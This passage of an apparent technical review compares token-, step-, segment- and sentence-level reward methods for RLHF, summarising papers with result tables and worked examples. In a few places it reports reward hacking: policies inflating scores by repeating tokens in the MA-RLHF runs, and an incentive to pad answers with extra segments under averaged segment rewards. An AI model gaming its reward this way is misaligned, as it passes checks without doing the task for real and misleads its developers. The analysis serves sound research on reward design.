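| Task | Base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
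|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions | LLaMA3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA | 0.22 | 0.22 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 1.67 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED raised the reward in every row, though only from 0.218 to 0.222 for LLaMA summaries. GPT-4's margin improved clearly in three rows and hardly moved in the others. The clearest mismatch is LLaMA3 on questions, where the reward rose by 1.66 points and the margin by half a percentage point. ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on questions with both LLaMA and LLaMA3, the only models the team tried it on. This is further evidence against treating attention as credit.

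RED also made little difference to RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers instead of using a critic. When LLaMA answered questions, RED raised the reward by 0.33 points with RLOO and by 2.02 with PPO. Standard RLOO uses only the total score of each answer. RED would have no effect on it, because RED shifts the total scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

Redistribution can also speed up learning of the wrong behavior. One task used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. With RLOO and a fixed weighting of the two scores, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%. RED improved both scores in most of the other comparisons on this task.

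### Token rewards from a DPO-trained model

Reinforced token optimisation (RTO), from Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, takes its token rewards from a second language model. Developers first train that model with DPO on the preference pairs. They then compare the probability it gives each token with the probability under the reference model:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

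If DPO training lowers the probability of "closest" from 0.6 to 0.2, that word receives a reward of $-1.1\beta_1$. If it raises the probability of "farthest" from 0.3 to 0.7, that word receives $+0.85\beta_1$. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards, together with the usual KL penalty and a response-level score at the last token.

The justification comes from the theory behind DPO. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for a true token reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and let $V^*$ be its value function. Then

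$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. The method uses the DPO model in place of $\pi^*$, so it assumes that DPO has come close to the best policy. The preference data constrains only totals, so we cannot use it to check this assumption for each token.

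RTO requires an additional round of DPO training, and the DPO model must compute probabilities for every answer sampled during PPO. Zhong and colleagues offset this by using a response-level reward model with 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, which also allows a smaller critic. They consider the total computational requirements comparable to those of ordinary RLHF.

The full method does more than redistribute the score, because the DPO rewards also change an answer's total. To separate the two effects, Zhong and colleagues ran a version that subtracts the sum of the DPO rewards from the last token's reward, which restores the total to the response-level score. They also ran versions of RTO that deliver the same DPO rewards at the end of each sentence or at the end of the answer. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those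 of a fixed opponent. The first benchmark corrects for length and the second for style.

| Training with Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RTO, rewards at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, rewards at sentence ends | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, rewards at the end of the answer | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Rewards at every token, original total | 27.5% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5% | 16.2% |

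Restoring the original total made little difference, so most of the gain came from shaping. The first three rows are unusually clean evidence for finer rewards, because the reward function and the total are the same and only the timing of the reward differs. But they do not measure the harm from noisier fine labels, because the errors in the total are identical at all three levels.

RTO also matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues support this result with a proof that finding the best answer can take exponentially fewer samples with exact token rewards than with exact scores for whole answers. Rewards inferred from comparisons are not exact, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

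### Other comparisons with the same reward at two levels

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues also derived token rewards from ordinary preference pairs. They trained a model to rewrite rejected answers as the preferred ones and to leave preferred answers unchanged. Each token earns 1 point until the answer first differs from the model's version. From there on, a token loses 1 point if the model would have written a different one and gets 0 otherwise.

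They then trained policies either on these token rewards or on their sum. In safety dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the token-level policy to the starting model 88% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 81% at 7 billion. It preferred the summed-reward policy 71% and 64% of the time. The token-level policies also stayed more useful, while the summed-reward policies moved further towards refusing requests. On dialogue summaries, the token-level policies' advantage was only 3 percentage points at both sizes, much less than the reported spread of the results.

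In *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers a search query by writing a document's identifier token by token. They compared one reward for the whole identifier with a separate reward for each token, using GRPO as the optimiser in both cases. The token reward measures how similar the model's internal state is to that of a frozen model writing the correct identifier. Every token also receives a bonus if the complete identifier is right, and tokens beyond the correct length are penalised.

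| Correct document ranked first | Before reinforcement learning | One reward per identifier | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.3% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MS MARCO | 38.1% | 39.1% | 39.6% |

Token rewards did better on both datasets, but the single reward alone produced 84% of the total gain on Natural Questions and 66% on MS MARCO. The conditions also favoured fine-grained rewards, because Zhao and colleagues knew the correct identifier for every training query and could compare the model's output with it position by position, so the reward did not depend on noisy human preferences. An open-ended answer has no single correct sequence of tokens to compare it with.

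## Asking for judgements of steps and spans

Developers can also ask for new judgements about the parts of an answer, which redistribution does not add. A judge can mark each step as right or wrong, edit the faulty part of a bad answer, or write a critique that quotes particular passages. Each method needs its own rule for turning the judgement into a reward.

### Step labels for mathematics

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label the steps of mathematical solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The labellers knew the correct final answer. They marked a step positive if it was right and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if it was ambiguous. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. In the seasons answer, they would mark the first three sentences positive and the fourth negative, and leave the last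 two unlabelled.

This stopping rule makes step labels easy to compare with verdicts on whole solutions. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label give the same information. If it is wrong, the step labels also show where the first mistake is. The rule also keeps the effort of the two kinds of labelling similar, because a judge without an answer key has to find a mistake before rejecting a whole solution.

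The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. They mostly saw solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random did.

The process reward model (PRM) learned to predict, after each step, the probability that the step was correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If the PRM gives 0.95 to each true sentence of the seasons answer and 0.2 to the false one, the whole answer scores about 0.15. The product also favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.86 and twenty give 0.54.

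The PRM chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model reached 72.4%, according to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

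The two models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers to label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. But a single model supplied all the labels, so the experiment left out disagreement between annotators.

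An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer errors between outcome labels and step labels on grade-school problems. The selected solutions had wrong final answers 14.8% of the time with outcome labels and 14.1% with step labels. Step labels did reduce reasoning errors, from 4.4% to 3.5%. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study had too few step labels to show their full benefit.

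### Step scores as training rewards

Lightman and colleagues tested selection among finished solutions and did no reinforcement learning. An error in the PRM leads to one bad choice during selection, but during training the policy can learn to repeat whatever earned the mistaken score. Training also usually adds step rewards instead of multiplying probabilities, so a policy may add easy steps to raise the total.

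Later results from training are mixed. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with different combinations of process and outcome reward:

| Reward | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
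| Process only | 63.7% |

Process reward alone did best, but mixing a small share of it into the outcome reward gave worse results than outcome reward alone. With 1,319 test questions, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, and training runs can differ by more than that, so the 10-point gap between the two pure rewards is more convincing than the order of the mixtures.

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents also did better with process rewards than with outcome rewards alone. They solved 78.7% of the tasks in one benchmark and 64.8% in another.

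Liu and colleagues report the opposite for mathematical reasoning. Training on PRM scores alone collapsed, and multiplying them by the outcome reward gave only small, inconsistent gains. Their method, PAPO, therefore uses PRM scores only to compare the reasoning in correct answers. Another method, VPPO, uses a PRM to find the first error, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest.

Both methods limit the influence of the PRM. *VeriGate* justifies this for mathematics, where a program can reliably check the final answer but a learned PRM may be biased or poorly calibrated. In tasks without such a check, the outcome reward is also a learned judgement, so this argument for trusting it over step scores is weaker.

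Labels that stop at the first error also don't teach a PRM how to score the steps after a mistake, which it may have to do when it is used to train a policy. In the seasons answer, the fifth and sixth sentences are true and don't depend on the fourth, but in a proof every later line may depend on the mistake. *ProcessBench* can miss this weakness because it tests only whether a model finds the first error. PRMBench, as *GPRM* (2026) describes it, tests whether the model finds every error.

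### Labels from people, AI judges and continuations

Step labels can come from people, from an AI judge that reads the solution, or from the success rate of sampled continuations. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label.

They tested the PRMs on *ProcessBench*, where a PRM must find the first error in a flawed solution and report no error in a correct one. F1 combines the PRM's accuracy on these two kinds of solution. The last column of the table shows how often each PRM picked a solution with the correct answer when choosing from eight.

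| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, all problems | F1, grade-school problems | F1, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even with less than a third as much data. The AI judge's labels and the continuation labels covered the same solutions, so the difference in their results is due to the labels. Continuation labels worked well on easy problems and poorly on hard ones.

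The labelling rule explains much of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran eight continuations from each step and, for their "hard" labels, counted the step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that the model solves it from there only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a negative label. If a step is wrong but the model recovers from it 20% of the time, the step gets a positive label 83% of the time.

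Running more continuations would fix the first error but make the second worse. Models also recover from mistakes more often when they check their own work, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this as a source of overestimated labels. Both errors arise because continuations measure the chance of eventual success, which is close to what an advantage needs but isn't the same as whether the step is correct.

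To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions in which the AI judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this subset gave much better error detection than training on continuation labels alone, and about the same as training on all of the AI judge's labels.

The best-of-eight results reverse the order of the three sources, but the differences are small. Taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than any of the PRMs. This test, like the one Lightman and colleagues used, counts a solution as right if its final answer is right, so it does not penalize a PRM for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A PRM that selects solutions well may therefore still give misleading rewards to individual steps.

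### How accurate step judges have become

By 2026, step judges were much better at finding mathematical errors. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared many of them on *ProcessBench*:

| Judge | Labels used to train it as a judge | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model's judgements | 78.3 |
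| Claude-4.7-Opus | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained with TIPS | Verdicts on 3,200 whole solutions | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

In TIPS, Fan and colleagues' own method, the model writes out a check of the solution, labels every step, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend directly on the step labels, but checking the steps carefully makes a correct verdict more likely, so training reinforces careful checking.

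Fan and colleagues derive a condition for this to work. Let $Z$ be the written check, $\mathbf{Y}$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes the check. If the verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R)$$

The left side is the amount of information the check contains about the steps. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, so $H_b(P_e)$ is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the check must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps. If it would leave 0.6 bits, the bound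 is negative and doesn't show that the check contains any information about the steps.

The last case resembles many agent tasks, where an agent can make a poor move and still succeed. On multi-turn tasks with tools, TIPS only raised the share of attempts in which the model found the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%.

People agree well on such tasks. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labelled each step and agreed 89.1% of the time (kappa 0.77), although open-ended tool use made some steps ambiguous. Even with good accuracy on single steps, errors add up over a whole attempt. If a judge is right on 89% of steps and their mistakes are independent, they get the first six steps all right only about half the time.

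Outcome labels work much less well for PRMs that assign scores without writing out a check. Fan and colleagues trained two such PRMs on 3,200 solutions with a 4-billion-parameter base model, and both had an F1 below 29, compared with 77.7 for TIPS on the same base model. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found very low F1 for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels, and concluded that step annotations remain important for locating errors. A developer who wants to avoid collecting step annotations therefore needs a judge that can reason through the solution.

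### Editing the worse answer

A judge can correct parts of an answer instead of labelling them. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had Claude-2 make small edits to the worse answer of each preference pair. They then used the edited version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The procedure would also work with human editors.

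The reward model gives every token a reward, and an answer's score is the average. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to make the edited version score higher. If the two versions are equally long and the unchanged tokens keep their rewards, those tokens cancel. The loss then depends only on the changed tokens, here the sets $U_1$ in the edited and original versions:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U_1} r_t^{\text{edited}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U_1} r_t^{\text{original}}\right)$$

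For the seasons answers, changing "closest" to "farthest" isolates the error almost perfectly. The tokens before the edit have the same context in both versions, so their rewards are equal and cancel. The tokens after the edit have different contexts, so the reward model may assign part of the difference to "July" or even to the full stop. Ruling this out requires assuming that unchanged tokens keep their rewards.

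Averaging also weakens the signal from a short edit. If "farthest" scores 2 points higher than "closest", the averages of the two 90-token answers differ by only 0.02, and the formula predicts a 50.6% preference for the better one. For a 95% preference based on that word alone, "farthest" would have to score about 270 points higher.

The method also assumes that every edit is an improvement and that the editor changes nothing unnecessary. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer lists iron among the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The editor replaces iron with aluminium but also rewrites and lengthens the next sentence. The reward model may then learn to reward the editor's style and level of detail as well as the correct fact.

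An AI judge compared the trained models, all based on LLaMA-7B, with a fixed reference model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original preference pairs, one reward per answer | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per answer | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

The edited data accounts for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained, so most of the benefit came from better comparisons. Token rewards add only 0.4, well within the margin of error, although they cut PPO training time from four hours to two. Claude models did both the editing and the judging, so shared preferences may account for some of the gain from the edited data.

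### Turning critiques into token rewards

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) turns written criticism into token rewards. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a short critique, and quotes phrases that help or harm the answer. A smaller reward model learns to produce the same critique and quotations. Each token in a good phrase then gets a reward of +1, each token in a bad phrase gets −1, and all others get 0. PPO uses these rewards with the usual KL penalty.

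If a critique of the seasons answer quotes "closest to the Sun in July", every quoted word gets −1, including harmless ones such as "the".

Some criticisms don't apply to any particular span. In one example from the paper, the critique is that a summary leaves out the writer's fear that a manuscript will be rejected, and the phrases marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". GPT-4o's instructions allow this, because it can mark a phrase as bad if something more important should replace it. But the policy learns to avoid those words and gets no direct signal about what to add.

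Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on three tasks. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary, and the code column averages four tests. The last column gives an AI judge's score.

| Feedback | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (programs that pass) | Questions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Step labels | 0.254 | 60.3% | not tested |
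| Phrases chosen without written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Phrases chosen after written reasoning | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

The quality of the judgements mattered more than whether they applied to phrases, steps or whole answers. When GPT-4o chose phrases without reasoning first, the resulting rewards did worse on code and questions than a single score per answer. Step labels also did worse than a single score, even though the PRMs had F1 scores of about 80% on their own labels.

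Asking for more labels didn't help either. In another test on summaries, the judge labelled individual tokens and marked about 70% of them, mostly verbs and function words, while the quoted phrases had covered only about 30%. ROUGE-L fell to 0.196. Phrases chosen by people gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, almost as good as GPT-4o's.

These comparisons change the source of the feedback as well as its level. The single score came from a reward model trained on preference pairs, while the phrase rewards came from GPT-4o's critiques. The 3.6-point gain on code therefore combines the effects of finer credit assignment and a different, perhaps better, judge.

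The phrase rewards were also noisy. Human checkers approved 94% of the reward model's annotations on code, 86% on summaries and 82% on questions, but approving a marked phrase is easier than finding it independently. On questions, GPT-4o also marked as bad only 46% of the tokens that the reward model did, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o marked. On code the figures were 84% and 71%. Wang and colleagues argue that missed tokens do little harm because they earn a reward of 0, while a reward with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

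### Is token feedback three times as effective?

Wang and colleagues also claim that token-level feedback is nearly three times as effective for early credit assignment. The figure comes from the weights PPO uses to pass rewards backward. If token $k$ receives its reward $r_k$ immediately, that reward contributes $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}r_k$ to the advantage of an earlier token $t$. If the same reward arrives only at the last token $T$, it contributes $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}r_k$. The ratio is

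$$\frac{(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}}{(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}} = (\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$$

With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a reward 20 tokens before the end, this is $0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$. It changes quickly with both numbers:

| $\gamma\lambda$ | Reward 20 tokens before the end | Reward 100 tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 169 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

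The factor of 2.8 therefore comes from the choice of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. A developer can remove the difference by setting both to 1, which requires no new feedback but makes the advantages noisier.

The calculation also holds the critic's predictions constant. With a good critic, "closest" gets a negative advantage even if the reward comes at the end. The larger weight also applies to wrong labels, so if a judge penalises a true phrase 20 tokens before the end, that mistake counts 2.8 times as much. In the experiment on summaries, Text2Grad converged 22% faster than PPO, a much smaller gain than one might expect from the formula.

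### When finer judgements earn their cost

Finer judgements are most useful when a judge can check each part without assessing the whole answer. This is often possible for a line of algebra, a factual sentence or a block of code, but a judge usually needs the whole answer to assess an omission, a poor order of topics or an unsuitable tone. Wang and colleagues left step labels out of their test on general questions because the answers had no clear steps and labelling them would have used six to eight times as many tokens.

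Locating an error also becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. Suppose each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. For a 5-step solution, a perfect verdict on the whole provides 0.77 bits of information on average, and the location of the first error provides 1.3 bits. For a 50-step solution, 92% of attempts contain an error, so learning that an attempt is wrong adds little information. The verdict provides 0.39 bits on average and the location provides 5.3, almost 14 times as much.

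That advantage depends on a judge who can find the error. On the hardest problems in Zhang and colleagues' test, even the PRM trained on human labels located the first error in only 30% of flawed solutions. Expert labels are expensive. Building the *Hard2Verify* (2025) test, which evaluates step judges on difficult recent mathematics, took more than 500 hours of human work. Many open-source judges did worse on this test than larger proprietary models.

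AI judges can be very cheap by comparison. GPT-4o's annotations for Text2Grad cost less than half a cent per answer, and the phrase rewards added 9% to 11% to training time. At that price, the main drawback of a finer judgement is the damage done when it is wrong. Where a program can check final answers, developers can use the results to train a step judge, as Fan and colleagues did, and reserve expert labels for testing it.

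## Rewards for sentences, segments and groups of tokens

Developers can get feedback on units between the token and the whole answer by labelling steps or spans. They can also let several tokens share one advantage, or use preferences between complete answers to train a reward model that scores segments. The last two methods avoid much of the labelling, but each needs a rule for dividing the answer into units.

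### Groups of tokens that share an advantage

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups consecutive tokens into macro actions, a term from planning research for a series of small actions that counts as one decision. The policy still writes one token at a time, and an ordinary reward model still scores only the finished answer. By default, a new group starts every $n$ tokens, where $n$ is usually five. The critic predicts a value at every token, and the group's value is the average of these predictions. PPO then computes one advantage per group and applies it to every token in the group.

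Grouping tokens reduces the number of steps between a token and the final score. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a prediction error at the end of the 90-token seasons answer reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{89}$, or about 0.01. With groups of five, the first group is 17 steps from the last, so the weight is 0.42. Token-level PPO with $\lambda = 0.99$ would give almost the same weight. Chai and colleagues list 0.95 for all their runs, so their results do not separate the effect of grouping from that of a larger $\lambda$.

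They trained Gemma models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the grouped version to ordinary PPO.

| Task | Model size | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, groups | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2B | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| Summaries | 7B | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| Dialogue | 2B | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
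| Dialogue | 7B | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

Each win rate comes from 50 prompts and has a sampling error of 5 to 7 percentage points, so the evidence is much stronger for summaries than for dialogue. On programming problems, where test results replaced the reward model, a 7B model solved 9.5% at the first attempt with token groups and 7.0% without them. Gains on question answering were very small, and Chai and colleagues stopped those runs early because the policies had begun raising their scores by repeating tokens.

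In the 7B summary experiment, training with groups of tokens was unstable at a KL coefficient of 0.05, so Chai and colleagues lowered it to 0.01. If the PPO baseline kept the higher value, as their list of settings suggests, the weaker penalty may explain part of the gain in reward.

They also tried groups of 3, 5 and 10 tokens, and a single group for the whole answer. All of these earned higher reward scores than token-level PPO. Groups of 10 scored highest in dialogue. The single group scored highest in summarisation, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from groups of five. In one example, the policy trained with a single group summarised a post about an overweight cat in a run-on sentence of 74 words. The summary contradicts itself by giving a second cat both the same weight as the first and a normal weight.

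Treating the whole answer as a single group gives every token the same advantage, as RLOO does. Yet RLOO scored 0.81 on summaries with the 2B model, slightly below PPO, while the single group scored higher than groups of five, which scored 1.40. Both methods assign credit to the whole answer, so the unit of credit can't explain the gap. One remaining difference is the baseline, since RLOO compares each answer with other samples and the grouped method uses the critic.

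The update rule in the paper also differs from the published code. The rule limits the change in the probability of a whole group, while the code limits each token separately. If each of five tokens becomes 5% more likely, the group becomes 28% more likely, which exceeds the rule's limit of 20%, but none of the five tokens would reach that limit in the code.

Chai and colleagues compared fixed groups with groups formed by several other rules. One rule ends groups at phrase boundaries in a grammatical parse. Another extends a group as long as each new token makes the group more predictable on average. Code results are the share of problems that the 2B model solved on its first attempt.

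| Rule | Summaries, reward and GPT-4 win rate | Dialogue, reward and GPT-4 win rate | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 1.40, 78% | 1.55, 58% | 5.45% |
| Grammar | 1.37, 78% | 1.64, 62% | 5.56% |
| Predictability | 1.27, 72% | not reported | 5.26% |

The differences are small. In dialogue, the grammar rule won two more of 50 comparisons than the fixed-length rule. A fourth rule drew group lengths at random from 2, 3, 5 and 10, and GPT-4 gave its summaries the best marks for relevance, coherence and consistency. Meaningful boundaries therefore seem to matter little here, probably because the groups have no quality scores of their own and a boundary only determines which tokens share an advantage.

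### Segments that begin where the model is uncertain

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, give each segment its own reward. They assume that the start of a phrase is harder to predict than the words that follow it. A segment therefore begins wherever the entropy of the model's next-token prediction exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. They compute the entropy with the model from before reinforcement learning, so the rule stays the same as the policy changes.

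The reward model scores every segment, and the average over an answer's $T$ segments is the answer's score:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Training fits these averages to ordinary preferences between whole answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. No one labels the segments.

Segment rewards must be put on a suitable scale before PPO can use them. Opening phrases such as greetings tend to get low rewards, so subtracting one overall mean would train the policy to leave them out. Yin and colleagues instead estimate the mean and spread of rewards at each relative position in an answer and use those values to normalise each reward. They then divide each normalised reward equally among its segment's tokens.

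The experiment compared several units of text for assigning rewards, using reward models trained on a mixture of public preference datasets. Each table cell shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Unit with its own reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.89%, 25.1% | 14.93%, 14.5% | 16.31%, 10.4% |
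| Whole response | 27.05%, 31.3% | 19.39%, 19.5% | 21.20%, 18.7% |
| Sentence | 25.56%, 32.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.05%, 34.0% | 26.19%, 28.5% | 25.11%, 30.4% |
| Token | 27.82%, 27.2% | 22.48%, 23.2% | 23.84%, 26.0% |

Segment-level rewards did best in every column, although their lead over token-level rewards on AlpacaEval with Llama is only 1.3 points, within the sampling error for 805 prompts. The "sentences" in this comparison also end at commas and colons, so many are clauses. The sentence-level policy wrote the longest answers on both benchmarks, which lowers its length-corrected result.

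Yin and colleagues also tested the effect of the reward model separately from the timing of its rewards. When they gave the average segment score only at the end of the answer, the Phi-3-mini policy reached 27.15% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as with an ordinary response-level reward model. The segment reward model was therefore no better at scoring whole answers, and the gain came from how PPO received the scores. When they instead used the ordinary reward model to score segments, the result fell to 14.39%, below the starting model. A reward model trained only on complete answers scored individual segments poorly, just as it did sentences in the earlier experiment with score differences.

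But the gain also depended on the scaling and on how they spread the rewards within a segment:

| Change to the segment method, Phi-3-mini | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.05% | 34.0% |
| No normalisation | 19.64% | 29.9% |
| One mean and spread for all segments | 17.34% | 31.3% |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 20.30% | 29.2% |
| Whole reward at one token per segment | 25.98% | 39.1% |
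| Full reward repeated at every token | 26.34% | 23.0% |

On AlpacaEval, all five variants did worse than ordinary response-level rewards. Changing the normalisation shifted the result by 11 to 14 points, while switching between segment and response rewards shifted it by 4. A different version did best on Arena-Hard; it placed each segment's whole reward at a single token and produced longer answers.

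The reward model learns from the average segment reward, whereas PPO maximises the sum, so the policy can increase its total reward by adding segments that lower the average. Suppose an answer has ten segments with rewards of 0.5 each, and the policy adds ten more with rewards of 0.2 each. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so the reward model ranks the longer answer lower, but the sum rises from 5 to 7. Normalising by position reduces this incentive because a typical segment then gets a reward of about zero, but the policy can still increase its total by adding segments that are slightly better than typical.

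### Sentence scores learned from whole-answer preferences

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* also learns from preferences between complete answers, but combines the parts differently. A separate language model called SaT divides the text into sentences, and a special marker shows the reward model where each one ends. Let $R_i$ be the score of the text up to the end of sentence $i$, and $R_0$ the score of the prompt alone. The reward for that sentence is the change $R_i - R_{i-1}$, and the score of the whole answer is a weighted sum:

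$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(R_i - R_{i-1})$$

The weights are positive, and the model learns them along with the scores. A weight is larger when the model's representation of the text so far is closer to its representation of the complete answer.

Unequal weights are essential. With equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel, as they do in RED, and leave an ordinary response-level reward model. Rearranging the sum shows how much training affects each intermediate score:

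$$r(x,y) = w_nR_n - w_1R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(w_i-w_{i+1})R_i$$

The score after sentence $i$ affects the comparison only to the extent that sentences $i$ and $i+1$ have different weights. If the fourth and fifth sentences of the seasons answer have equal weights, the comparison does not directly constrain the score after the fourth, so it provides little information about how to divide credit between the two sentences.

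The policy update has no critic. Apart from the KL penalty, a token's advantage is the sum of the weighted rewards for its own sentence and all later ones. Suppose each true sentence in the seasons answer earns 0.1 and the false one −0.5:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (false) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, total given at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, reward after each sentence | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

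Sentence rewards give the false sentence the largest penalty. They also stop it from lowering the advantages of later sentences, but it can still lower those of earlier ones.

The paper tested this difference by comparing two 3B Llama policies on AlpacaEval. Both used the same sentence-level reward model, but one received a reward after each sentence and the other received the total at the end. An AI judge preferred the first policy 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% after correcting for length. With 805 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.8 points, so the corrected result is modest evidence for giving rewards after each sentence. The first policy also beat one trained with token-level rewards, winning 53.4% of the time before the length correction and 62.8% after it.

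The quality of the sentence splitting mattered up to a point. Of the three SaT models used for splitting, the smallest gave the worst policy. The largest improved the result by only 0.06 percentage points over the middle one and lengthened training by about 20%.

### Training only on segments that agree with the verdict

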